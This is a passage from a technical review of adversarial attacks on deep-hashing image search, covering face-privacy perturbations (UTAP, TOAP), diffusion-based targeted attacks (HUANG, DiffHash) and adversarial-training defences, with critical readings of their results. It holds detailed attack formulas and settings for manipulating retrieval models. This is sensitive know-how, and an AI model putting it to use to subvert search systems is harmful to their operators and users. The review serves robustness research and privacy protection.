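The tests use 28 people from each of the face collections in the previous section's AdvHash comparison, with more than 500 photos per person. Tang and colleagues used 50 photos of each person to build the perturbation and put the rest, 12,370 and 11,413 photos, in the databases. The database photos, with the perturbation added, also served as queries. The score is MAP over the first 300 results, and the perturbation budget is 16/255.

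The table gives MAP in percent for 64-bit CSQ models on CASIA-WebFace, with UTAP first and AdvHash second. Rows are surrogate models and columns are victim models.

| | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 91.13 | 91.06 | 89.50 | 86.33 |
| ResNet34 | 5.00 / 8.60 | 29.60 / 89.18 | 38.60 / 80.04 | 27.25 / 64.09 |
| ResNet50 | 35.74 / 86.40 | 5.43 / 5.67 | 46.65 / 79.78 | 26.33 / 65.59 |
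| VGG16 | 46.65 / 86.90 | 58.24 / 89.21 | 6.49 / 3.53 | 16.95 / 50.38 |
| VGG19 | 31.56 / 87.22 | 27.95 / 89.47 | 22.43 / 69.66 | 5.13 / 6.38 |

On the surrogate, UTAP and AdvHash both bring MAP close to the lowest score that matters. But on other networks, UTAP leaves an average MAP of 34%, compared with 72% for DHTA and 78% for AdvHash. On VGGFace2, the averages are 40%, 80% and 84%. UTAP's weakest result there is when transferring from VGG19 to ResNet34, where MAP falls only from 96.0% to 62.4%.

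AdvHash also depends heavily on code length. Its ResNet50 patch leaves 5.67% on the 64-bit model used to build it but 80.21% on a 32-bit model with the same network. UTAP leaves 12.52% on that 32-bit model.

In their abstract, Tang and colleagues claim improvements of 10% to 70% in all black-box settings, but the lead over the next-best attack ranges from 0.8 to 60 points. It is smallest on VGGFace2, when the attack transfers between VGG16 models with different code lengths.

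### Adapted baselines and a small sample

None of the competing attacks was designed for this task. DHTA and the AdvHash patch of Hu and colleagues are targeted attacks that Tang and colleagues had to adapt. The third baseline, CWDM, by Xiao, Wang and Gao, is an untargeted attack on single images. The poor transfer scores are therefore little evidence of how well these attacks perform the tasks they were designed for.

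A plain universal perturbation would have been a fairer baseline. The closest thing to one is UTAP without its subtasks, which Tang and colleagues tested on three networks. Over the six transfers between them, MAP averaged 51% with this version, 43% with the full method and 75% with DHTA. About three quarters of UTAP's lead over DHTA thus comes from optimising one perturbation for all the photos, and the rest comes from the subtasks. The subtasks help more on the VGG16 surrogate itself, where they lower MAP from 22.32% to 6.49%.

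Tang and colleagues write that even the version without subtasks beats the earlier methods. It does on the transfers, but AdvHash does better on two of the three surrogates, with 5.67% against 9.67% on ResNet50 and 3.53% against 22.32% on VGG16.

The tests also cover only 28 people, the same ones whose photos helped to build the perturbation, so they don't show whether it would protect anyone else. Its budget of 16/255 is twice the limit Bai and colleagues set for DHTA, and people may care more about visible changes in their own portraits than an attacker would in a disposable query image.

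### Do shared centres explain the transfer?

The shared centres may be built into the CSQ models. In CSQ as Yuan and colleagues published it, 28 classes get the first 28 rows of a Hadamard matrix. Two 64-bit models that number the people in the same order therefore have the same 28 centres before training, even if their networks differ. The 32-bit models match too, because each of the first 32 rows of the 64-bit matrix is the corresponding row of the 32-bit matrix written twice.

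This agreement would not hold in a large database. With 64-bit codes, the matrix and its negative give 128 centres. If there are more classes than that, CSQ draws the centres at random, so separately trained models would generally have different ones.

HashNet is a better test because it has no preset centres. The table shows the MAP of 64-bit models trained on CASIA-WebFace under UTAP, again with surrogates in rows and victims in columns.

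| | CSQ, ResNet50 | CSQ, VGG16 | HashNet, ResNet50 | HashNet, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 91.06 | 89.50 | 64.77 | 54.83 |
| CSQ, ResNet50 | 5.43 | 46.65 | 21.30 | 23.41 |
| CSQ, VGG16 | 52.62 | 6.49 | 32.40 | 14.10 |
| HashNet, ResNet50 | 12.17 | 39.38 | 4.20 | 16.84 |
| HashNet, VGG16 | 62.31 | 34.19 | 39.70 | 6.96 |

(The paper gives two figures for the transfer from VGG16 to ResNet50 under CSQ, 52.62% here and 58.24% in the earlier table.)

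CSQ surrogates are not clearly better than HashNet surrogates at attacking CSQ models, although they should be if UTAP transferred because of shared centres. Against CSQ on VGG16, the HashNet surrogate on ResNet50 leaves 39% and the CSQ surrogate 47%. Against CSQ on ResNet50, the CSQ surrogate on VGG16 does better, but by at most 10 points. Sharing a network matters far more, since the HashNet surrogate on ResNet50 leaves only 12% on the CSQ model on ResNet50.

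A likelier explanation is that the perturbation disrupts visual features that many networks use to recognise faces. An untargeted attack only needs the victim model to produce a code far from the codes of the person's other photos, rather than one particular code.

The follow-up also casts doubt on the overall centre as an objective. *Three-in-One* compares perturbations built on one CSQ model and tested on four networks. Moving photos away from the overall centre left an average MAP of 27.7%, compared with 17.3% for moving them away from each person's own centre and 14.3% for using sub-centres alone. Adding the overall centre to the sub-centres weakened the attack slightly, raising MAP to 14.8%.

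Ties in the vote may be the reason. In the first 28 rows of the 64-bit Hadamard matrix, 48 of the 64 positions have 14 entries of +1 and 14 of −1. The overall centre's bit at these positions depends on the tie rule or a few stray codes, yet UTAP's objective weights it as heavily as a unanimous bit. Ties break differently in different random groups of people, so the arbitrary choices tend to cancel out over many groups.

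### Surviving a social network

The follow-up's method, three-in-one adversarial perturbation (TOAP), is designed to withstand the compression and resizing that social networks apply to photos. It trains the perturbation against a second network that imitates this processing by altering overlapping tiles of the photo, then the whole photo, and simulating JPEG compression. Training alternates between the network, which learns to restore the altered photo's pixels, features and hash code to those of the original, and the perturbation, which is adjusted to work despite the network. TOAP also replaces the overall centre with the combination of each person's own centre and the sub-centres.

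For a practical test, the researchers uploaded altered photos to three social networks, downloaded them again and used them as queries. They made the perturbations using a VGG16 model trained with a newer hashing method, deep hash distillation. The table gives the average MAP over four networks, including VGG16.

| | Facebook | WeChat | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84.8% |
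| DHTA | 78.8% | 77.9% | 69.4% |
| AdvHash | 64.1% | 65.8% | 62.7% |
| UTAP | 33.0% | 33.7% | 18.8% |
| TOAP | 23.2% | 26.1% | 17.5% |

TOAP improves on UTAP by 10 points on Facebook and 8 on WeChat, but by only 1 on Weibo. With 84 photos per method and platform, or three per person, the Weibo difference could easily be chance. UTAP still works fairly well after such processing, so the paper's general claim that existing methods fail is too strong. The claim fits AdvHash better, since slight blurring on the VGG16 model raised MAP from 5.6% to 81.1% under the AdvHash patch and from 7.6% to 21.9% under UTAP.

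### What an altered photo can protect

UTAP protects people only when the searcher uses an altered photo. A searcher who has an unaltered photo of the same person can still find that person's unaltered photos in the database.

Tang and colleagues also assume that the photos in the database are unaltered. Face search companies such as Clearview AI and PimEyes scrape the web, so if many people used these tools, altered photos would end up in the databases too. *Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with masks made for individual people and a search system that compares real-valued features. It measured recall, the share of a person's photos that a search finds when it returns as many results as that person has photos in the database. Recall was 71.68% without protection. It rose to 78.52% when both the query and the person's database photos carried a mask that only moved their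 features away from those of the originals, because the masked photos' features clustered together and a search with one masked photo found the others.

Protego adds a loss term that spreads out the features of a person's masked photos, which lowered recall to 18.09%. UTAP has no such term and gathers altered photos around −c. Because it does this to everyone's photos, a search might confuse one person with another, but small remaining differences could still distinguish them. Testing UTAP on a database of altered photos would show whether they do.

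Newer tools also avoid UTAP's need for photos of everyone in the database. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, make a reusable mask from one photo of the user. Their system, FaceCloak, generates a small set of synthetic photos of the same person, typically eight, with different poses, expressions and lighting. It then optimises one mask over the whole set. With the ArcFace recognition model as surrogate, the mask kept the right person from being the top match for 85.4% of photos, averaged over six recognition models, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier reusable mask. All six models are feature-based, so the result doesn't show how FaceCloak would perform against hashing.

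Later models also give the searcher an advantage. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won’t Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that users alter a photo once, before publishing it, and the change must fool every future model. They studied alterations meant to corrupt a recognition model's training, but the same problem applies to UTAP. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* describes how an operator can wait for better models, or train one to resist the perturbation, while the photos already collected stay unchanged.

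## HUANG and DiffHash, targeted attacks with diffusion models

The generators in ProS-GAN and TTA-GAN produce an altered image in a single pass. Two targeted attacks from 2025, HUANG and DiffHash, instead use a diffusion model, which makes an image in many small steps. At each step, the attacker can steer the image towards the target category, while the model pulls it back towards looking like a photograph.

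Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs in stages. After t stages, a photograph x has become

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and works backwards. At each step it removes part of the estimated noise, which gives a slightly cleaner image μ, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise with variance Σ. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in the detail. If the model starts from a photograph with only some noise added, it ends with a picture that resembles the photograph.

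### How HUANG steers each step

HUANG first builds a representation of the target category from a label and an image. To make a photograph of a dog retrieve trucks, the attacker supplies the label "truck" and a photograph of a truck. One network combines the two into a list of numbers, called the target semantics. A second network uses this list to reconstruct the label and produce a prototype code, as PrototypeNet does in ProS-GAN. Unlike HUANG, ProS-GAN derives its semantic representation from the label alone.

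Huang and Shen then add noise to the dog photograph and let a ready-made diffusion model remove it. At each step they replace the mean μ with

μ + sΣg − √Σ · (x_t − x)

The direction g has two parts. One brings the hash code of the current image closer to the code of the truck photograph, and the other makes the image's semantics more like the target semantics. The factor s sets how hard the attack pushes. The last term contains the residual, which is the difference between the current image and the original dog photograph. Subtracting it holds the result near the original. (The formula printed for the first part of g has the wrong sign and would drive the two codes apart.)

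Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 in the original and 0.60 in the current image, and the diffusion model proposes 0.58. Early on, √Σ might be 0.1. If s times g is 3 at this pixel, the push is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 and the pull is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the new mean is 0.60. Later, when √Σ has fallen to 0.02, the same values give a push of 0.0012 and a pull of 0.002. The attack therefore does most of its steering early, and the later steps mainly move the image back toward the original. However, the early images are noisy, and hashing models have not learned to produce meaningful codes for noisy images. This may be part of why HUANG works best with a moderate number of steps. Huang and Shen tried between 50 and 200, and found that too few left little room for the attack and too many added too much noise for it to work well.

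These steps do not use the prototype code directly. HUANG targets the code of one truck photograph, like the point-to-point attack that DHTA improved on, and relies on the semantics for information about the rest of the category.

### Scores against DPSH, HashNet and CSQ

The strongest rival in most of the tests is SAAT, Yuan and colleagues' gradient attack, which targets the code chosen by their weighted vote. The table gives t-MAP for 32-bit codes and includes EmbSTar, which Huang and Shen built with a generator and a copy of the victim model. The HUANG paper omits EmbSTar from its comparison, but the EmbSTar poster lists the same scores for every other rival, so the two sets of results appear to share a set-up.

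| Victim model and dataset | Clean | SAAT | EmbSTar | HUANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSH, FLICKR-25K | 55.9% | 63.1% | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| DPSH, NUS-WIDE | 46.4% | 51.3% | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| DPSH, MS-COCO | 35.6% | 45.7% | 53.7% | 55.9% |
| HashNet, FLICKR-25K | 47.0% | 56.4% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| HashNet, NUS-WIDE | 33.9% | 46.2% | 54.8% | 56.1% |
| HashNet, MS-COCO | 24.6% | 37.2% | 44.2% | 45.9% |
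| CSQ, FLICKR-25K | 52.2% | 61.4% | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| CSQ, NUS-WIDE | 41.5% | 49.0% | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| CSQ, MS-COCO | 30.4% | 41.6% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

HUANG gains 17 to 22 points over clean queries in these nine cases. It has the highest score at all four code lengths on every dataset and victim model. However, its average lead over EmbSTar across all 36 cases is only 1.7 points. Huang and Shen say they used diffusion because EmbSTar's training was unstable and had difficulty converging. The change seems to have improved convenience more than attack strength.

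The text of the HUANG paper reports average leads over SAAT of 11.68 points on DPSH, 19.67 on HashNet and 10.49 on CSQ. The DPSH and CSQ figures match the paper's table to within rounding, but the table gives 9.06 for HashNet. The 19.67 also conflicts with the leads the text reports for each dataset. Those average 10.4 points, while the leads for the three victim models average 13.9. The two averages should be equal because they come from the same 36 comparisons. On FLICKR-25K, the strongest attack on HashNet after HUANG is PTA, which attacks the ranking itself, and HUANG beats it by 6.6 points on average. The paper's claim to lead the best earlier attacks by more than 10 points therefore does not hold for HashNet.

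### Whose gradients HUANG uses

Huang and Shen present HUANG as a black-box attack, but its algorithm requires the gradient of a hashing model at every denoising step. They label this model the "targeted model" in their diagram and write that it also supplies the codes for training the prototype code. They never mention a surrogate model. As published, HUANG therefore takes its gradients from the victim model, which makes it a white-box attack.

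The ablations show how much depends on this gradient. The table gives t-MAP against 32-bit DPSH.

| Version of HUANG | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78.2% | 63.5% | 55.9% |
| Without the hash-code gradient | 61.7% | 50.1% | 41.5% |
| Without the target semantics | 65.9% | 54.7% | 45.8% |
| Without the residual | 69.4% | 57.9% | 47.3% |
| Without the fusion network | 72.6% | 60.1% | 53.0% |
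| Without the network for the prototype code | 75.4% | 62.9% | 54.2% |

Without the hash-code gradient, HUANG keeps only 21% to 29% of its gain over clean queries and falls below SAAT on all three datasets.

Huang and Shen may have used a surrogate without mentioning it, since they had used one for EmbSTar shortly before. DHTA gains 2 points on NUS-WIDE in this comparison, against 20 in the white-box tests of the ProS-GAN paper, so the rivals were probably attacking from a surrogate. If HUANG did too, its gain of 17 points is impressive. If it used the victim's gradients, the comparison is unfair, and 17 points is less than DHTA and ProS-GAN gained with the same access in the earlier tests. The scores are compatible with either explanation, so only the code or a statement from Huang and Shen could settle the matter.

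In the other ablations, removing the network for the prototype code surprisingly lowers t-MAP by less than 3 points, although the target code explained most of ProS-GAN's lead over DHTA. Removing the residual lowers t-MAP by 6 to 9 points, which is also surprising because the residual is meant to limit the change to the image. Perhaps the hashing model's gradient is a poor guide when the image drifts too far from a natural photograph.

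### How visible HUANG's changes are

HUANG's changes to the image are smaller than ProS-GAN's but larger than DHTA's. Against 32-bit DPSH, the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in units of 0.01, was as follows.

| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHTA | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| ProS-GAN | 2.38 | 1.75 | 2.11 |
| HUANG | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

On NUS-WIDE, HUANG changes pixel values by an average of about 3/255 of the brightness range. Huang and Shen state a budget of 8/255 for their experiments, but HUANG's algorithm has no step that cuts larger changes back to that limit. The residual affects every pixel but doesn't set a maximum change, so a few pixels could exceed the limit even though the average is well below it.

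### Other code lengths and cleaned images

Huang and Shen also tested whether images built on a DPSH model with one code length work on a model with another. The table shows how many t-MAP points each attack gains over clean queries on NUS-WIDE, with HUANG first and SAAT second. Rows give the code length used to build the attack, and columns give the victim model's code length.

| | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
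|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 15.4 / 3.5 | 12.3 / −0.2 | 10.0 / −4.8 |
| 32 bits | 13.7 / −0.7 | 17.1 / 4.9 | 17.9 / −1.2 |
| 64 bits | 12.8 / −4.6 | 18.4 / −0.5 | 20.5 / 4.1 |

HUANG keeps most of its gain when the code lengths differ. Images built on the 64-bit model even work slightly better on the 32-bit model than images built on the 32-bit model itself. SAAT, by contrast, does worse than no attack in every such case. This is hard to reconcile with the ProS-GAN paper, where DHTA, another gradient attack, lost only a few points when the code length changed. It suggests that SAAT performed unusually badly in these runs, so HUANG's real advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Huang and Shen did not report how HUANG performs when the network changes, which is a harder test.

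A search service might clean an incoming image before computing its code. Huang and Shen tried three ways of doing this:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail
- feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours or smooths the image
- randomised smoothing, which combines the model's outputs for many noisy copies

They report that all three lowered HUANG's t-MAP only slightly but lowered the rivals' much more, especially under randomised smoothing. They give these results only as a bar chart, without numbers, and they did not clean unaltered images for comparison. That omission matters because the rivals' t-MAP was only slightly above that of unaltered images to begin with. On FLICKR-25K, DHTA starts only 1.3 points above, so a larger fall would have to come partly from the effect of cleaning on the search itself.

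Huang and Shen credit HUANG's robustness to the way attack and denoising repeatedly counteract each other. This is plausible because a change that has already survived a denoiser should be harder to remove. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, tested the idea on image classifiers using DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure restored only 13.9 points of a classifier's accuracy under their diffusion attack, DiffAttack, compared with 52.4 under the diverse-inputs attack, which changes individual pixels. But it restored only 14.8 points under an attack that recolours the image without any diffusion model. Broad, smooth changes therefore seem to survive cleaning whether or not they come from a denoiser.

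### DiffHash turns a description into a hash code

HUANG still needs a label for the target. Liu and colleagues replace the label with a description of a target image, written by a language model. For example, given a photograph of a truck, they ask Fuyu-8B for five descriptions and discard any that CLIP, a network that compares text with pictures, scores as a poor match.

A text encoder then converts the description into numbers, and HashAlignNet, a small three-layer network, converts those numbers into the bits of a target code. Liu and colleagues train HashAlignNet on 5,000 images per dataset with three losses. The first aligns its text features with the hashing model's features for the same image. The second pushes each output towards +1 or −1, and the third makes the resulting code match the one the hashing model gives the image.

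A code based on a text description may be a better target than the image's own code. A sentence about a red truck on a motorway leaves out the lighting, the camera angle and most other details that can flip a bit in the image's code. If HashAlignNet gives similar codes to similar sentences, it averages over the images they describe, much as DHTA's vote averages over samples. The ProS-GAN paper tested its prototype code directly by searching with it alone, but Liu and colleagues do not do this with the text-based code.

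The attacker still needs access to the victim model's features and hash codes, or to those of a surrogate, because HashAlignNet learns from them.

### Editing the latent representation

DiffHash uses Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the image called the latent. An encoder produces the latent and a decoder turns it back into pixels. DiffHash denoises with DDIM, a method that can leave out the fresh noise. Each step then has only one possible result, so the attacker can run the steps approximately in reverse to find the noisy latent from which the model would rebuild the dog photograph. DiffHash adjusts this latent over 30 iterations and then decodes it.

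With the weights from the experiments, the attacker minimises

15 · J_code + J_recon + 8 · J_attention

- J_code measures how far the image's code is from the target code, with an extra penalty when their inner product falls below a set margin.
- J_recon penalises differences from the original latent and abrupt changes between neighbouring positions in it.
- J_attention is the variance of the diffusion model's attention map, which records how strongly each part of the image relates to the words that describe it.

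The attention term favors low variance, which spreads attention more evenly across the image. Liu and colleagues say the opposite, that the term keeps the model focused on the parts of the image that the text describes. Chen and colleagues, whose DiffAttack has the same kind of term, explain it more convincingly. They spread the attention evenly to distract the diffusion model from the main object, so that the model acts as an extra surrogate and the attack transfers better.

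It is also unclear which network computes the image's code in J_code. One equation refers to the hashing model, but the algorithm passes the latent to HashAlignNet. If the algorithm is correct, HashAlignNet is the surrogate during the attack, and the hashing model's sign function is not an obstacle because no gradient has to pass through it.

In the ablations, the three terms work better together. With J_code alone, t-MAP was 42.4%. Adding J_recon raised it to 59.5%, adding J_attention instead raised it to 66.8%, and using all three gave 82.1%. Without HashAlignNet, the full combination scored only 22.2%. As with HUANG's residual, a term that limits the change makes the attack stronger, possibly because staying close to a natural image keeps HashAlignNet's estimate of the code accurate. These tests must have used a different set-up from the main ones, since 82.1% is higher than any of DiffHash's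 main scores and some of the weaker versions scored zero.

### The pixel budget

Liu and colleagues set a budget of 8/255 for the rival attacks, which DiffHash almost certainly exceeds. J_recon penalises changes to the latent, but nothing in the algorithm limits how much a pixel can change or cuts back large changes after decoding.

Compression alone is likely to exceed the limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel. Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders* measured how accurately Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder reproduce MS-COCO photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. The original version scored 23.4 decibels and the best of the newer ones 24.5, which correspond to root-mean-square errors of about 17 and 15 steps. If every pixel stayed within 8 steps of its original value, the error could not be more than 8, so a typical photograph would exceed the limit before the attack changed anything. Larger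 images may lose less, and Liu and colleagues do not give the size they used.

Another indication comes from DiffAttack, which Chen and colleagues call an unrestricted attack. In their example, it changes at least one pixel value by 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.063 for attacks on pixels. People may still find such an image more natural, because smooth changes in shape or colour are less conspicuous than grain. Liu and colleagues show sample pictures that support this, but report no measurement of visibility. A fair comparison would limit the changes in DiffHash's images to 8/255 and score the images again.

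### DiffHash against CSQ

The main experiments attack CSQ models built on ResNet-50 and compute t-MAP over the first 5,000 results. The table gives t-MAP in percent for 16-, 32- and 64-bit hash codes.

| Attack | NUS-WIDE | FLICKR-25K | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 27.4 / 26.7 / 25.5 | 43.5 / 42.8 / 42.8 | 24.0 / 21.7 / 20.2 |
| Point-to-point | 39.4 / 35.9 / 42.5 | 59.9 / 57.2 / 52.4 | 31.0 / 29.6 / 28.9 |
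| DHTA | 40.0 / 36.1 / 43.3 | 50.9 / 52.4 / 52.1 | 30.8 / 29.5 / 29.1 |
| ProS-GAN | 67.0 / 74.3 / 69.4 | 63.4 / 61.0 / 57.6 | 34.7 / 55.7 / 50.2 |
| THA | 60.7 / 75.8 / 74.6 | 66.7 / 60.3 / 60.4 | 39.0 / 51.7 / 32.5 |
| PTA | 71.3 / 72.6 / 71.6 | 47.0 / 55.6 / 54.2 | 57.5 / 52.8 / 60.2 |
| HUANG | 57.1 / 58.6 / 63.6 | 60.2 / 61.2 / 59.4 | 48.2 / 49.4 / 50.4 |
| DiffHash | 69.1 / 80.0 / 77.6 | 65.3 / 62.7 / 61.3 | 62.5 / 59.4 / 61.5 |

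DiffHash has the highest score in seven of the nine cases. PTA beats it by 2.2 points on NUS-WIDE with 16 bits, and THA beats it by 1.4 points on FLICKR-25K with 16 bits. In the seven cases where it leads, its margin over the next-best attack is 0.9 to 5.0 points, which is modest for an attack with no limit on pixel changes. Its consistency across datasets is more notable, because each of its closest rivals does badly on at least one.

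DiffHash may succeed almost completely with most NUS-WIDE images and fail with the rest. Liu and colleagues say that more than 80% of queries on this dataset score above 90%. If that figure covers all three code lengths, whose average is 75.6%, the remaining queries can average no more than about 18%, which is below the clean score.

The DHTA scores are also suspiciously low. In the original experiments, DHTA beat the point-to-point attack everywhere. Here, DHTA scores lower than that attack on FLICKR-25K at all three code lengths, and the two are within a point of each other on the other two datasets.

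A second comparison covers 32-bit DPH, HashNet and DPSH models, again built on ResNet-50. DiffHash gains 23 to 43 points over clean queries on MS-COCO, but on NUS-WIDE it gains 7 points against DPH and only about 2 against HashNet and DPSH. Against DPSH, THA outperforms DiffHash on NUS-WIDE (71.3% to 67.2%) and PTA outperforms it on FLICKR-25K (62.6% to 59.1%), so the claim that DiffHash consistently outperforms earlier attacks is too strong.

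HUANG's scores in this comparison need particular caution. On NUS-WIDE, Liu and colleagues list 56.11% against HashNet and 63.49% against DPSH, below the clean scores of 61.98% and 65.34%, so HUANG appears to make the search less likely to return the target. Liu and colleagues most likely copied HUANG's scores from its own paper, which reports exactly the same figures but with clean scores of 33.85% and 46.39%. HUANG gained 22 and 17 points over those baselines.

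### Transfer to five other networks

Liu and colleagues also tested the attacks on hashing models built on five other networks.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-10 | VGG-11 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.6% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| DHTA | 11.1% | 10.6% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| THA | 39.0% | 36.6% | 33.3% | 37.4% | 35.2% |
| ProS-GAN | 49.1% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 45.2% | 43.4% |
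| PTA | 48.6% | 46.5% | 45.3% | 45.5% | 42.2% |
| HUANG | 34.1% | 42.7% | 51.4% | 49.3% | 50.5% |
| DiffHash | 65.3% | 65.1% | 67.3% | 61.1% | 62.2% |

DiffHash scores 61% to 67%, compared with 42% to 49% for ProS-GAN and 11% to 12% for DHTA. Its lead over the best rival on each network ranges from 12 to 19 points, far larger than in the main table. Liu and colleagues attribute this lead to the text, which describes what is in the target image rather than how a particular network represents it. The freedom to make larger changes could explain the lead equally well, since large changes to an image's content should affect many networks in similar ways.

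The size of the gains also needs explaining. DiffHash gains 54 to 60 points over clean queries on these unfamiliar networks, more than in any of the nine main tests on the model it was built for, although attacks normally lose strength when they move to another network. Liu and colleagues do not name the dataset, and the clean scores of 7% to 9% match none of those in the main table, so these results must come from different data or a different way of scoring. They also do not say whether they retrained HashAlignNet for each network. If they did, the attack had information about every victim network, and the table would not measure transfer.

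### Running time and later work

Both attacks are slow. On NUS-WIDE, Liu and colleagues measured 19.5 seconds per image for DiffHash and 30.1 for HUANG, compared with 0.06 for ProS-GAN after ten hours of training. Including that training, ProS-GAN becomes faster overall than DiffHash after about 1,850 images. The true number is somewhat lower because the table lists no training time for either diffusion attack. Neither has to train the diffusion model, but HUANG trains its two semantic networks and DiffHash trains HashAlignNet.

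HUANG and DiffHash appear to have had no direct successors in 2026. The nearest later work, *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025), uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a hashing model's training images. This threatens the privacy of the people in them but does not change what a search returns.

Outside hashing, Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (2026) that diffusion attacks that change only the initial latent make poor use of the many denoising steps, and that text prompts make the optimisation unstable. They use the intermediate denoising states instead. HUANG already intervenes at every step, and DiffHash's algorithm also updates the latent during denoising. The warning about text is more relevant to DiffHash, although DiffHash uses the target's description to choose a code rather than as a prompt for redrawing the image.

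## Attacks against hashing models trained to resist them

The victim models in the earlier sections were trained on ordinary photographs. Engineers can make a model harder to attack with adversarial training, in which they alter the training images as an attacker would and train the network to give the right output anyway. The right output is a label for a classifier but a code for a hashing model, so a defender, like a targeted attacker, must decide which code best represents a category.

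### The pharos code

In their 2023 evaluation, Wang and colleagues answer with the pharos code, which is close to the codes of relevant images and far from those of irrelevant ones. With relevant codes pᵢ and irrelevant codes nⱼ, the pharos code is the code b that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ [ wᵢ · d(b, pᵢ) − vⱼ · d(b, nⱼ) ]

The weight wᵢ is larger for images that share more labels with the query, and vⱼ is 1 for images that share none.

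The solution comes from treating each bit separately. Replacing every distance with (K − b·p)/2 leaves a constant plus

−½ Σₖ bₖVₖ, where Vₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢpᵢₖ − vⱼnⱼₖ)

Bit k appears only in the term bₖVₖ, and the whole expression is lowest when every such term is positive. Each bit should therefore have the same sign as Vₖ:

b* = sign( Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢpᵢ − vⱼnⱼ) )

The double sum counts each relevant code once for every irrelevant image, and each irrelevant code once for every relevant image. With equal weights, this amounts to subtracting the average irrelevant code from the average relevant one, so irrelevant images can't dominate the result just because there are many of them.

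In this example, dogs are relevant and trucks are not.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | + | + | − | + |
| Dog 2 | + | + | − | − |
| Dog 3 | + | − | − | + |
| Truck 1 | − | + | − | − |
| Truck 2 | − | + | + | − |
| Dog average minus truck average | 2 | −2/3 | −1 | 4/3 |
| Majority vote of the dogs | + | + | − | + |
| Pharos code | + | − | − | + |

Two of the three dogs have +1 at the second position, but both trucks do too, so the pharos code has −1 there. The pharos code is slightly further from the dogs than the majority vote is (1 bit on average instead of 0.67) and much further from the trucks (3.5 bits instead of 2.5).

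### PgA, a fast test of robustness

The pharos-guided attack, PgA, is untargeted. It pushes an image's code towards the opposite of the pharos code, here (−,+,+,−). Suppose the query has the same code as dog 2. HAG would flip all its bits, giving (−,−,+,+). That code is 2 bits from both dog 3 and truck 2, so a dog would still tie for first place. The code PgA aims for is 0 bits from one truck, 1 bit from the other and at least 2 bits from every dog.

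PgA also concentrates on bits that still need to flip. For each bit, it multiplies the network's output by the pharos bit to get uₖ, which ranges from +1 (full agreement) to −1 (full disagreement). It drops bits with uₖ below −0.8 from the objective and weights the rest by uₖ + 1.6. This weighting improves the attack only slightly. On NUS-WIDE with 32 bits, PgA lowers MAP to 11.5% with it and 11.9% without it. PgA takes 100 gradient steps and 0.04 seconds per image, compared with 0.58 seconds for HAG.

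A strong attack matters most when measuring a defence, because a weaker one makes the defence look more effective than it is. On 32-bit FLICKR-25K models hardened with the defence from the THA paper, MAP was 45.6% under HAG, 40.7% under SDHA (the 2021 attack that weights images by average precision), and 33.8% under PgA. Testing with HAG alone would therefore have overrated the defence by about 12 points compared with PgA. Running an attack for too few steps can also overrate a defence, since PgA's effect levels off after about 20 steps on ordinary models but only after about 50 on hardened ones.

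### THA's defence and SAAT

In the THA paper, Wang and colleagues proposed the first defence for deep hashing alongside their targeted attack. The defence, which later papers call ATRDH, generates altered images with the targeted attack and trains the model to give each one a code close to the original image's. The original image's code may itself represent its category poorly.

SAAT, short for semantic-aware adversarial training, uses a category code instead. Yuan and colleagues call it the mainstay code, m, and compute it with essentially the same formula as the pharos code. Training alternates between two steps:

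1. The inner attack alters each training image with seven PGD steps, so as to move its code as far from m as possible.
2. The outer step adjusts the network to minimise

−(λ/K) · m·tanh(f(x′)) + μ · ‖tanh(f(x′)) − sign(f(x′))‖² + J_original(x)

The first term pulls the altered image's code back towards m, and the second keeps the outputs close to binary values. The third is the hashing method's original loss, which preserves performance on ordinary searches. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 and μ to 0.0001, and trained for 20 epochs.

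The inner attack and the first term of the outer loss push the same quantity in opposite directions, so the network trains against the most damaging change that seven steps can find. THA's defence trains on images aimed at another category, which may not be the most damaging ones. *CgAT* (Wang, Lin and Li, 2022) develops a similar scheme around a "center code".

### Scores before and after training

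Yuan and colleagues trained DPH models to resist attacks, then attacked them again with a budget of 8/255. The table gives MAP for 32-bit codes, where higher scores mean a better defence.

| Dataset and query | Ordinary training | THA's defence | SAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K, clean | 82.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| FLICKR-25K, HAG | 21.7% | 42.4% | 43.8% |
| FLICKR-25K, SDHA | 19.4% | 37.8% | 40.5% |
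| NUS-WIDE, clean | 77.5% | 64.6% | 60.5% |
| NUS-WIDE, HAG | 13.3% | 41.9% | 52.7% |
| NUS-WIDE, SDHA | 13.0% | 40.4% | 52.2% |
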